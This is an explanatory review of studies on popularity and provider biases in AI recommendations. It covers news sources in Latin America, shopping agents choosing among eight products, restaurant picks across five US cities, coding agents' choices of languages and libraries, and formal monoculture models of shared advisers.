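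Travel software favoured popular places long before language models. In *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory*, Bellogín, Dietz and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the data, which consist largely of old records of where people went. Famous sights have the most visits, so a system that learns from visits recommends them again. Many travel articles probably have a similar bias, so reading more of them won't necessarily help a model find quieter places.

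Even when the user names a little-known place, the assistant's advice can still be generic. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024), in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, asked GPT-4 and four open models for advice about towns around the world, without web search. They scored each answer by how rare its words were in answers about other places. Answers about Sub-Saharan Africa scored 37 to 43% lower than those about North America, which suggests more generic advice. Countries that appeared more often in a large collection of training text tended to get more distinctive answers (correlations of 0.45 to 0.53). Search might help more here than in choosing between Prague and Ioannina, because a query that names the town can find local pages.

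### Which websites the answers draw on

An assistant can recommend common options while drawing on less popular websites. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared ordinary Google Search with Gemini and with AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's results. Both AI systems were significantly less likely than ordinary search to retrieve popular websites, and they retrieved more pages from Google-owned sites.

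This doesn't contradict the popularity bias in brands, because an obscure blog can recommend the most famous running shoe. For 36.2% of the brand mentions that Monaco and colleagues checked, the name appeared only on websites that didn't belong to the brand. The blog's recommendation would count as exposure for a small site in an audit of sources, but as another mention of Nike in an audit of brands.

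Different systems also find different pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026), which summarises several audits, reports an average Jaccard index below 0.2 for the sources that Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini retrieved for the same queries. In another audit it cites, nearly 30% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results shown alongside them.

Yet each system can repeatedly cite the same few websites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined answers from four engines about politics, health and the environment. A handful of websites received a disproportionate share of the citations, and most of the others received only one or two. A simple count of websites would not reveal this concentration, because a tool can cite hundreds of websites over a month and still get much of its material from five of them.

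### News from Latin America

People who ask an assistant for news leave the choice of source to it. Someone who asks what happened at a protest in Lima may get an account from a Peruvian newspaper or from an American broadcaster. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested how this choice changes when people move from a search engine to a language model.

The study used 1,901 events from nine countries. All took place in April and May 2025, after the training cutoff of every model whose cutoff is known. The study turned each event into a question and sent 49,207 requests to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four models with web search. Each request came from either the event's country or the United States, and was in either the local language or English.

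To measure diversity, Kerche and colleagues imagined picking one news outlet at random from each of two answers. Let $S_i$ and $S_j$ be the outlets in answers $i$ and $j$. The chance of picking the same outlet twice, averaged over all pairs of answers, is

$$C = \text{average of } \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i|\,|S_j|}$$

and $1/C$ is the *effective number* of outlets. If one answer has four outlets, another has five and they share two, the chance is 2/20, or 10%. If every pair of answers were like this, the effective number would be 10, however many outlets appeared in total. As with the inverse of the HHI, a few outlets that keep returning pull the number down.

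The table gives the effective number for questions about events in the same country.

| System | Local user, local language | User in the US, English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 12 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29 | 33 |
| Grok 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Google | 24 | 80 |
| Yahoo | 45 | 83 |
| Bing | 54 | 87 |

In English, every model drew on a narrower set of outlets than every search engine. For local users the results were mixed. Switching from Google to Grok would give them news from a wider range of outlets, but switching to GPT-4o mini would narrow the range. The gap is larger in English mainly because the search engines return many more outlets, not because the models return fewer.

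The models were more consistent in giving local users less local news than search engines did. On average, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were from the country of the event. The share was 3.6 percentage points lower for GPT-4o mini, 9.2 for Claude, 9.5 for Grok and 11.6 for Perplexity. GPT-4o mini's share was not significantly lower than that of Google, which returned the least local news of the three search engines.

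A higher local share isn't always better. Of the 1,901 events, 771 involved more than one country, so a foreign newspaper may be an obvious source for them. The researchers removed events that didn't belong to a country, but they seem to have missed at least one. A question about weekend events in the Quad Cities, an American metropolitan area, is listed under Mexico, perhaps because the headline mentions Cinco de Mayo. Such cases lower the local share for every system, so they don't explain why models had lower local shares than search engines.

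The researchers didn't have the same data for every system, which may have affected the comparison. They had only the sources GPT-4o mini cited, but all the pages the other models retrieved and the top ten results from search engines. If GPT-4o mini retrieved many outlets but cited the same few, its search would look narrower than it was. The companies have also released several newer models since these versions of GPT, Claude and Grok, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

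Most of the models' disadvantage disappeared when people asked in the same languages (Spanish, Portuguese or French) from the United States. Perplexity's shortfall went from 11.6 points to 1.5 and Claude's from 9.2 to 4.1, while Grok and GPT-4o mini returned slightly more local news than the average search engine. The models may therefore make less use of a person's location than search engines do. Perplexity did not appear to adjust its answers to location at all. If this is the cause, adding the country to the model's search queries might recover some of the missing local news, but Kerche and colleagues did not test that.

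## Choosing from a list: shopping agents and restaurant picks

When an assistant answers from memory or a web search, an option can be left out before the model compares it with others. A shop's results page or a list of local restaurants in the prompt gives the model every option, which should widen its choices. Two large experiments tested this, one on shopping and one on restaurants, and in both the models repeatedly failed to choose some of the available options.

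### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES to test *shopping agents*, models that can operate a web page and buy something on a user's behalf. The page showed eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings, and the agent worked from a screenshot. The eight product categories included staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. The prompt told the agent to choose a good product for a typical person and put it in the basket. The researchers shuffled the products' positions between trials.

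The study first appeared in August 2025, and its October revision gives results for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same broad findings for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview on a later poster with the same title.

The agents concentrated their purchases on certain products, though not always the same ones. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness-watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%. An even split would give each watch 12.5%. Among the staplers, the agents never bought the ones from Amazon Basics or Arrow. They could see all eight staplers, so poor recall can't explain this, and obscurity probably doesn't either, at least for Amazon Basics.

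Those two staplers may have been worse buys than the others. Every trial also described the same typical shopper, so an agent that judged consistently and ignored position would have bought the same stapler every time. The variety in these shares must therefore come from randomness in the models and from their tendency to choose products in certain places on the page. In a real shop, that tendency could instead reduce variety, because many customers see a similar ranking, often with bestsellers near the top, and their agents would all tend to choose the same few products.

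### How position changes the choice

To measure what moves an agent, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added badges ("Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or a warning of low stock). They then fitted a *conditional logit* model, a standard tool in economics for studying choices among a few alternatives. It gives product $j$ in trial $i$ a utility of

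$$U_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}}^{\top} x_{ij} + \sum_{t} \beta_t\, \text{badge}_{t,ij} + \beta_p \ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_r\, \text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_n \ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ records the product's row and column, and $\text{badge}_{t,ij}$ is 1 if the product has badge $t$ and 0 otherwise. The $\beta$s measure how much each feature affects the agent's choice, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. The term $\theta_j$ covers everything about the product that stays the same, including its name and picture, so the model can't separate the appeal of a famous brand from the appeal of the product itself.

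The agent buys the product with the highest utility. If $V_{ij}$ is the utility without the noise, the chance that it buys product $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

Adding $b$ to a product's utility multiplies its odds of being chosen by $e^b$. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient on ratings is 4.913, so an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.49 to utility and multiplies the odds by 1.63. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, so the extra 0.1 stars raises its chance to 15.4%. The same increase in rating would raise a 10% chance to 20.3% with GPT-4.1 and 16.0% with Gemini.

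The table gives the chances of purchase that the position estimates imply for eight identical products.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, first | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, second | 8% | 4% | 6% |
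| Bottom row, third | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, fourth | 5% | 4% | 12% |

Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini are all more likely to pick a product in the top row, but no single position is best for all three. With GPT-4.1, a product at the top left would sell about nine times as often as the same product at the bottom right. With Claude, the top left is worse than any other place in the top row. With Claude or GPT-4.1, moving a product up from the bottom row helps it about as much as halving its price, but with Gemini the move only makes up for a price about 17% higher.

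The agents still favoured certain positions when the researchers replaced the screenshot of the page with a ranked list of product data without images. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini the third. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced this bias. When the prompt also told them to prioritise price, they became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but they still favoured some positions.

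Without that instruction, the badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to about 8 or 9%. If shops mostly give such badges to products that already sell well, popularity could influence the agent even when the brand name doesn't.

Agents can also miss a product that is plainly better. In a separate test, the options were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. Older models often missed small discounts as well. When one product was 1% cheaper than the rest, Claude Sonnet 3.5 bought a different one in more than 63% of trials. Larger differences in price or rating led to fewer mistakes.

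### Updates and rewritten descriptions

An agent's favourites can change when its developer updates the model. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares in the mock shop shifted substantially, though the products were the same. The model also switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row. Makers therefore can't assume that a product one version often chooses will be as popular with the next.

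Sellers can also influence the agents through their own listings. In each category, Allouah and colleagues recorded what an agent bought in 200 trials and randomly chose one product that had made some sales. They showed a second model the page, the product's features and all the market shares, and asked it to rewrite the product's description without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the 200 trials with the products in the same shuffled positions.

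Rewrites raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most rewrites had no clear effect, and the averages come largely from 6 of the 24 combinations of agent and category. These include a phone cover with Gemini, which gained 23.6 points, and a mousepad with GPT-4.1, which gained 21.8.

Monaco and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewriting product pages moved them up by only 0.02 places. Their pages were long and their rewrites could not add facts. In the mock shop, the agent saw only a short listing, so a rewrite could mention a useful feature that the original left out. The mock-shop study also measured only which product the agent bought, which a small improvement can change. Neither study shows whether better wording can get agents to buy a product they otherwise never buy, because the researchers left such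 products out of the rewriting test.

### Restaurants in five cities

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, tested much longer lists than eight staplers and far more kinds of people than one typical shopper. They asked for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. For each neighbourhood they described 320 people, covering every combination of eight age groups, five income levels, two sexes and four kinds of visitor, from local resident to tourist.

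The models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered every request twice, once with no list and once with a list of 100 real venues, for nearly a million answers in all. Every answer had to contain ten names, and all the models ran at temperature zero.

When the models had no list to choose from, 31.1% of the different names they produced matched no real venue nearby. This was more common in neighbourhoods whose restaurants had fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews. The venue database dates from 2024, so a restaurant that opened later could count as invented. When Chen and colleagues added listings from 2026, the same neighbourhoods still had the highest rates, but that doesn't show how much the older database inflated the 31.1% figure.

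The models also left out most of the restaurants that do exist. On average, 94.2% of the food venues within 5 km of a neighbourhood's centre appeared in none of a model's 320 answers. Some of these omissions were unavoidable, because the answers had room for at most 3,200 different names. If 8,000 venues were in range, at least 60% would be left out. The number of venues nearby was by far the strongest predictor of the share left out.

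Newer models named a larger share of venues at least once. The share rose from 2.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 8.9% with GPT-6 Luna, and from 4.7% to 9.6% between the two Gemini models. With web search, GPT-6 Luna left out about as many venues in two cities and significantly more in the other three. The neighbourhoods with the worst coverage were mostly the same with and without search, and made-up names became significantly less common in only two cities. These results fit Monaco and colleagues' finding that search left popular brands with about the same lead, although Chen and colleagues tested search on only one model.

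### Missing knowledge and selective attention

A restaurant may be missing from a model's recommendations because the model has no information about it, or because the model has that information but picks other places. Chen and colleagues call the first an *epistemic failure*, which better information could fix, and the second an *allocative failure*, which would remain even with complete information. They tested this with fixed lists. For each neighbourhood, they picked 100 real food venues at random from those within 5 km of its centre, put the names and addresses in the prompt, and told the model to choose ten.

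Made-up names almost disappeared, but on average a model still never picked 41.5% of the venues on a list. Choosing ten at random for each of the 320 people would have covered practically every venue, while giving everyone the same ten would have left out 90%. The descriptions of the people therefore widened the range a lot, though a venue counts as covered even if a model picked it only once in 320 answers.

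The models also tended to leave out the same places. All five never picked 18.8% of the venues, about nine times the 2.0% expected if their omissions were independent. All five picked 24.2% at least once, compared with an expected 4.3%. In the mock shop, agents often favoured different products. This is compatible with the restaurant result, because models can leave out the same options and still favour different ones among the rest.

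Some of this agreement may be sensible. The lists were random samples of food venues, including coffee shops and fast-food outlets, and any adviser asked for a restaurant might skip a kiosk that sells only coffee. We should therefore expect the models to agree more than they would if each omitted venues independently. List order may also contribute. Chen and colleagues drew each list once with a fixed random seed and don't mention shuffling it between requests. If the order stayed the same, a position effect like the one Allouah and colleagues found may have made every model less likely to pick venues near the bottom.

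The test also probably does not fully separate the two kinds of failure. The model is given only a restaurant's name and address, so it must rely on memory for the food, prices and quality, and it has little basis for choosing a place it has no information about. Part of the 41.5% could therefore be due to missing knowledge. Adding a menu, price range and rating for every restaurant would show how much of the neglect remains when the model can compare them.

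The venues that models did pick are consistent with this. The number of Yelp reviews was the best predictor of whether a model ever picked a venue, and a one-standard-deviation increase in its logarithm was associated with 39% higher odds. Models also favored venues with more visits and higher spending per customer. The average Yelp rating barely mattered, with 2% higher odds per standard deviation. By these measures the popularity bias is modest, and most of the variation between venues remained unexplained.

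### Different restaurants for different people

Everyone in a neighbourhood faced the same 100 venues, so Chen and colleagues could see how a person's description changed the picks. Income mattered most. Compared with the restaurants picked for people in households earning under $25,000, those picked for people in households earning over $200,000 had 37% fewer visits and a typical transaction more than twice as large. Tourists got more expensive and less visited places than local residents with the same income, while children and teenagers got cheaper and much busier ones than adults. Women got slightly cheaper and less visited restaurants than men. How strongly a model favours popular places therefore depends partly on how the user is described.

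Some of this is what a good adviser would do, since people on low incomes often can't afford expensive restaurants. To control for this, the researchers ran a further test of GPT-4o-mini in which everyone had the same budget of $35 to $45 per person, depending on the city, which was enough for about 80% of the venues. Of the 13 differences between groups that had been statistically significant, 8 remained so. The restaurants recommended to the richest group still cost $13.30 more per transaction than those recommended to the poorest.

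Chen and colleagues regard these remaining differences as bias based on expectations about groups. That seems right for a poorer person who wants to spend the whole budget on a special dinner and may never see the restaurants a richer person would be shown. But someone with little money may be glad to spend less than the maximum, so not all of the $13.30 is error.

### Why chains could lose customers

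If models prefer the familiar, McDonald's should do well out of restaurant recommendations. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, it loses more than any other brand for which they give a figure. They compared each venue's share of real visits, $s_i^{\text{real}}$, with its share of a model's recommendations, $s_i^{\text{model}}$. They then supposed that a fraction $\alpha$ of all restaurant visits in a neighbourhood followed the model instead of people's present habits:

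$$\Delta\text{visits}_i = \alpha\,(s_i^{\text{model}} - s_i^{\text{real}})\,N$$

where $N$ is the total number of visits. Multiplying the change in visits by the venue's median spend per transaction gives the change in revenue.

With $\alpha$ at 10%, and averaged over the models and cities, each McDonald's would lose about $42,000 a year and each Chick-fil-A about $36,000. Independent restaurants would gain about $14,000 each. Fast-food outlets in general would lose about $13,500 each, while seafood restaurants and bars would gain more than $20,000.

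This is compatible with the models' preference for venues with more visits, because the two results use different benchmarks. If one restaurant has ten times as many visits as another, a model may pick it more often, but probably not ten times as often. The popular restaurant then gets a larger share of recommendations than it would under equal exposure, but a smaller share than it has of the market. The simulation also gives all ten names in an answer equal weight, so no venue can have more than 10% of a model's recommendations, however many people already go there.

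A chain's fame also belongs to the brand, while the model picks individual venues. Most people know McDonald's, but few write articles or long reviews about a particular branch, and people asking for a restaurant usually want something more interesting. An independent restaurant with two thousand reviews is a small firm but is well known locally.

A narrow set of recommendations can favour small firms as a group while leaving most of them out. Imagine a neighbourhood with 20 chain outlets and 80 independent restaurants. The chains together get 40,000 visits a year, and the independents get 60,000, or 750 each. The assistant always names the same ten independents. If a tenth of all visits follow its advice, the chains lose 4,000 visits and the independents gain 4,000, an average of 50 each. But each of the ten gains 925, and the other 70 lose 75 each. In the formula, too, any venue that the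 model never recommends loses the fraction $\alpha$ of its visits, whether it is a chain or a family business.

The dollar amounts depend on strong assumptions. The simulation gives all 320 descriptions equal weight, so a quarter of the people asking are tourists and an eighth are under 18. It also assumes that people are equally likely to follow any of the ten suggestions, and that the visits the assistant redirects are typical of all restaurant visits. This last assumption probably exaggerates the chains' losses. Someone who wants a quick burger on the way home doesn't need to ask an assistant, but someone planning a dinner with friends may well ask one, and might have gone to an independent restaurant anyway.

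Total spending isn't fixed either. The number of visits stays the same, so a person who moves from a burger bar to a seafood restaurant spends more. Real households might make up for the expensive meal by eating out less often, which would also reduce the independents' gains.

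## Languages, libraries and services chosen by coding assistants

An assistant asked to build a web app has to choose a programming language, probably a database and often many *libraries*, which are packages of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts. A *coding agent*, an assistant that edits a project's files and runs commands itself, builds these choices directly into the product. A user who doesn't read code may see only the finished app and never learn that there were alternatives.

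Changing the choice later also takes a lot of work. Replacing a database, for example, means moving the data and rewriting the code that uses it.

### Python by default

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, first published in March 2025 and since revised) tested eight models that are all old by now: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, two Claude 3.5 models and four open models. Its percentages may not hold for current models.

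For libraries, the study used 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the libraries in the reference solution. The models often used NumPy, a numerical computing library, where it wasn't needed. It appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The prompt told the models to use an outside library, which could have encouraged this, but other wordings gave similar results.

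Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. Twist and colleagues see this as a lack of diversity, since thousands of Python libraries are in wide use. But the reference solutions used 34, so the low count may reflect the tasks.

Better evidence comes from requests to start a new project, which each model answered 100 times. For a web server, the models used Flask, from 2010, in 88% of responses and FastAPI, from 2018, in 9%, although FastAPI was gaining stars faster on the code-hosting site GitHub. Stars are bookmarks, which the study used to measure momentum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask, while five of the models never used FastAPI. Stars don't predict the choice well, either. For computing spread over several machines, the models most often chose Dask, although Ray and Celery had more stars.

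The models also preferred Python when they could choose any language. Each used it for 90 to 97% of general programming tasks. Twist and colleagues then described five projects where they considered Python a poor choice because speed or control over memory matters, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. Seven of the eight models mostly wrote the trading platform in Python, and none of the 4,000 responses used Rust, a language designed for this kind of work. One of the five projects, a library for running tasks in parallel, is a less convincing example, because Dask and Celery are Python libraries of roughly that kind.

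The models often recommended different languages from the ones they used. When researchers asked them to rank the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 cases, and some rankings left out Python. The models probably draw on articles that compare languages when they rank them, but follow the usual patterns of their training code when they write programs. So people can't find out which language a model will use by asking it separately for a recommendation.

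### What Claude Code installs

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested newer models for the research company Amplifying. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on four new projects, with requests such as "add user authentication" that never named a tool. The requests covered 20 tool categories, with five phrasings for each. Three Claude models answered every request three times, giving 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 had an identifiable main choice.

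In some categories, the agent nearly always chose the same tool. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, got 94% of the picks in its category, and the payment service Stripe got 91%. Across all categories, the agent's most common choice, made in 12% of picks, was to write the code itself instead of using an outside tool.

Fame doesn't explain these choices. Redux, a well-established tool for managing data in web apps, came up in 23 responses but was never the main choice, and neither was the well-known database MongoDB. As with Craftsman drills, the models can name these products but don't choose them when the request is open-ended.

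Newer models also chose newer tools. To connect one JavaScript project to its database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma (2019) 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle (2022). These figures come from at most 15 responses per model. Ong and Vikati suggest that more recent training data caused the change, but Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for both models, so something else, such as tuning, probably matters more here.

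This later study repeated the requests with Fable 5, a more capable Claude model. The table compares its most common choices with those of the three earlier models. Each Fable figure is based on only 21 to 55 picks.

| Task | Three earlier models | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing and release | GitHub Actions 94% | GitHub Actions 100% |
| Payments | Stripe 91% | Stripe 100% |
| Ready-made buttons and menus | shadcn/ui 90% | shadcn/ui 52% |
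| Managing data in the browser | Zustand 65% | TanStack Query 53% |
| Temporary storage of results | Redis 42% | Own code 57% |
| Switching features on and off | Own code 69% | Own code 71% |

Fable wrote its own code in 21% of all picks. In one case, it built a login system because Supabase, the outside service, needed an account that only a person could create. A sign-up requirement can therefore rule out an option, however good or well known it is. But writing custom code may only postpone the usual choice. For about a third of these custom solutions, Fable named an outside product that could replace them later, and for all 16 custom caches it named Redis.

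All of these shares come from one company's agent. The three earlier models chose the same top tool in 18 of the 20 categories, which is unsurprising because they probably share much of their training. The results can't show whether the agent picks Stripe because it is better or because the training text mentions it more. The existing code nearly forced some picks, since the agent always chose FastAPI again for a project already built with it.

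Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) suggests that many defaults are not universal. OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code had the same top choice in 7 of 12 categories, but in 6 of those 7 they both chose to write the code themselves. The only outside tool they agreed on was Grafana, for collecting logs. The comparison left out payments and automatic testing, where Claude's defaults were strongest, so Codex may share those. Amplifying sells private benchmarks to companies that make such tools, which have more reason to buy one if they believe that agents' choices determine their sales.

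### Popularity or the provider's own products?

A Google model that proposes Google's cloud storage may simply be proposing a popular service. To separate the two explanations, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, compared models with independent ones. Their benchmark of May 2026 has 20 programming scenarios, such as sending messages between programs, that need an outside service which several large providers offer. For each scenario, they calculated

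$$\text{bias} = p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{controls}}$$

where $p_{\text{model}}$ is how often a model uses its own provider's services and $p_{\text{controls}}$ is how often models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI use those same services. If a Google model uses Google in 60% of its answers and the controls do so in 45%, the bias is 15 percentage points. Popularity should affect both numbers, so most of its effect cancels out.

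Of the ten models linked to a provider, six clearly favoured that provider. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias, at 18.8 points. The bias was usually larger when models worked as agents and built a project of ten files. All seven models tested this way favoured their own provider, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 39.2 points. Showing the models the alternatives did not reliably reduce the bias.

The models also tended to keep using the provider they chose first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google's share in later files with unrelated tasks was 90.3%, though that may partly reflect a general preference for Google. Qwen 3.6 Plus is more telling because it used its owner, Alibaba, in the first file in only 4.5% of runs, but Alibaba's share in the later files of those runs was 77.8%. However, that figure comes from about nine runs. A human developer might also prefer to use one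 provider for everything to avoid extra accounts and bills.

Catal and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence of intent. A company's own manuals and code may be more common in its training data, for example. They did not test Anthropic's models. The comparison of Claude Code with Codex does cover them, but it has no independent controls. Codex chose Statsig, which OpenAI had bought, for 27% of requests about switching features on and off, and Claude never chose it. Claude chose Bun, a program for running JavaScript, 63% of the time and Codex 13%. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, after the training cutoff that Amplifying lists for the Claude model tested, so text about the purchase can't have caused the preference. At least one of the requests was also for something faster than the project's existing program, which gave the models a reason to replace it.

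### What people actually use

If coding agents keep installing the same tools, use should become more concentrated. Among the 51 tools for building AI agents listed in *ADK Arena* (2026), the top five already get over 93% of the downloads. This is a snapshot of one young field, so it can't show whether coding agents caused the concentration. Downloads also include copies that other packages install automatically. Anthropic's package ranked second, with 103.8 million downloads a month, although only about 3,300 people had starred it.

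More is known about the supply of new software, which has been growing faster. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted new packages in public registries. In Python's registry, the monthly number grew by 1% a year between the release of ChatGPT and February 2025, when coding agents arrived, and by 23% a year afterwards. In Rust's registry, annual growth rose from 19% to 123% between the same periods. The timing doesn't prove that agents were the cause, and a registry can fill up with packages that hardly anyone uses.

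Rust's growth is still notable because none of the models that Twist and colleagues tested ever chose it. Malo and colleagues also describe Craft, a suite of office and design programs that reached 2.6 million lines of Rust after 12 days of public development. At least 61% of the recorded changes credit an AI tool. Current agents can therefore write a lot of Rust, although the people running the project may have chosen the language.

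Data on language use don't show a simple shift towards the language that models used to favour. According to GitHub's *Octoverse*, TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with stricter rules, overtook Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the most used language on the site. GitHub attributes this partly to stricter languages making agents' code more reliable. Many web frameworks also now start new projects in TypeScript, which would increase its use even without agents. It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* adds that nearly 80% of new projects used six languages, but one year's figure can't show whether that share is rising.

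Agents seem to use a wide range of libraries in established projects, but this variety probably reflects people's earlier choices more than the agents' own. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that five agents had proposed to projects with over 100 stars. The agents used 3,988 different outside libraries, compared with about 40 in the earlier tests, but only 1.3% of the changes added a new library to a project. Use was also somewhat concentrated, with React appearing in 36% of the JavaScript and TypeScript changes that used any outside library.

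The libraries that agents added themselves are a better test of their preferences. These were also varied, with 1,119 different libraries among 2,128 additions, although much of the variety came from a few changes that set up whole new projects. Testing whether concentration is growing would require market shares of competing libraries from before coding agents spread to the present, which these figures don't provide.

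### What a common default is worth

Popularity improves software more than it improves a physical product such as a drill. When thousands of projects use a library, people find its faults sooner and write more guides to it, and employers can more easily hire someone who already knows it. Models' training data also contains more examples of its use, so the code they write with it is more likely to work. One project's use of a library doesn't leave less of it for others. For an ordinary project, the popular choice will often be the right one.

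A widely used library may get security fixes quickly, but they help only projects that install a fixed version, which weakens the security argument for choosing such libraries by default. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied 117,062 changes that agents and people made to the external packages in their projects. Agents chose a version with an already known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, and on balance the agents' changes made security worse.

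Newer tools face a barrier because there is less text about them for models to learn from. In an interview reported by InfoQ (2026), Idan Gazit, who leads the GitHub team behind the coding assistant Copilot, said that developers now also consider how much help a model will give them with a language. A language that models handle badly may therefore lose users even if it is better, which would leave less new code for later models to learn from. Being the default may not keep a project healthy, either. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that developers who work through an assistant have less direct contact with open-source projects, and that many maintainers depend on this contact to benefit from their work.

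A newer tool can succeed against an established one, as Drizzle did against Prisma, but Drizzle had about three years to accumulate mentions in the training text. A tool released after a model's training ends has none, so an agent can use it only if somebody names it or a search finds it.

How badly a poor default harms the user depends largely on how hard the choice is to undo. A hobbyist whose agent draws charts with an older library probably loses very little, but a firm that discovers after two years that Python is too slow for its trading platform may have to rewrite the platform.

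## Formal models of many choosers sharing one adviser

If thousands of people ask similar assistants where to stay, many of them will try to book the same few holiday flats. Only one party can stay in each flat in a given week, so most will have to take something else. This problem doesn't arise with software libraries, because any number of projects can use the same one. Researchers have studied the problem mainly in hiring, where several firms may use the same software to rank the same applicants and each applicant can take only one job. Their models show that people can be worse off sharing an adviser, even one more accurate than their own judgment.

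### Two firms and one algorithm

Most later work builds on the model in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In this model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm knows it. The firms instead rely on rankings that tend towards the right order but contain random errors.

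Each of the two firms chooses whether to rank candidates using its own recruiter or a shared algorithm. The recruiters' errors are independent of each other. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available. Candidates accept any offer.

The firm that hires first should use the algorithm, because its ranking is more accurate than a recruiter's. The choice is harder for the second firm. If its competitor has already hired the algorithm's top candidate, the algorithm can only offer the runner-up from the same ranking, with the same errors. A recruiter is less accurate but ranks the candidates independently.

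### Two travellers and three flats

Suppose two travellers need a flat for the same week, and three are free, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either traveller. In the *Mallows model*, a standard way to describe noisy rankings, each pair of flats in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by $q$. A ranking with $d$ such pairs therefore has probability

$$P = \frac{q^d}{1 + 2q + 2q^2 + q^3}$$

The denominator makes the probabilities of the six possible rankings add up to 1. A ranking with $q = 0$ is always right, and one with $q = 1$ is random. Let $q$ be 0.50 for each traveller's own judgment and 0.46 for a shared assistant. A traveller then ranks the best flat first 57.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the assistant.

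The table gives the expected value of a traveller's flat, averaged over going first and going second.

| The traveller uses | The other uses own judgment | The other uses the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| The assistant | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each traveller does better by using the assistant, whether the other ignores it (2.277 rather than 2.241) or uses it (2.236 rather than 2.229). So both use it and get 2.236 each, which is less than the 2.241 each would have got if both had ignored it.

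Sharing the assistant raises the expected value of whoever goes first from 2.429 to 2.472. It lowers the other traveller's from 2.054 to 2.000, so the second traveller loses slightly more than the first gains. When the first traveller fails to take the best flat, the other gets it 73% of the time by using their own judgment, but only 68% of the time by taking the assistant's second choice. The assistant's rankings are better on average, but one that puts the wrong flat on top is probably among its worse ones.

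Neither traveller has a reason to take the other's loss into account. If only one of them uses the assistant, the two flats are worth 4.51 in total, compared with 4.48 when the travellers make two independent judgments. If the other traveller then switches to the assistant too, that traveller gains 0.007 but the first loses 0.041, and the total falls to 4.47. The total is therefore highest when only one of them uses the assistant, but the one without it would gain by switching.

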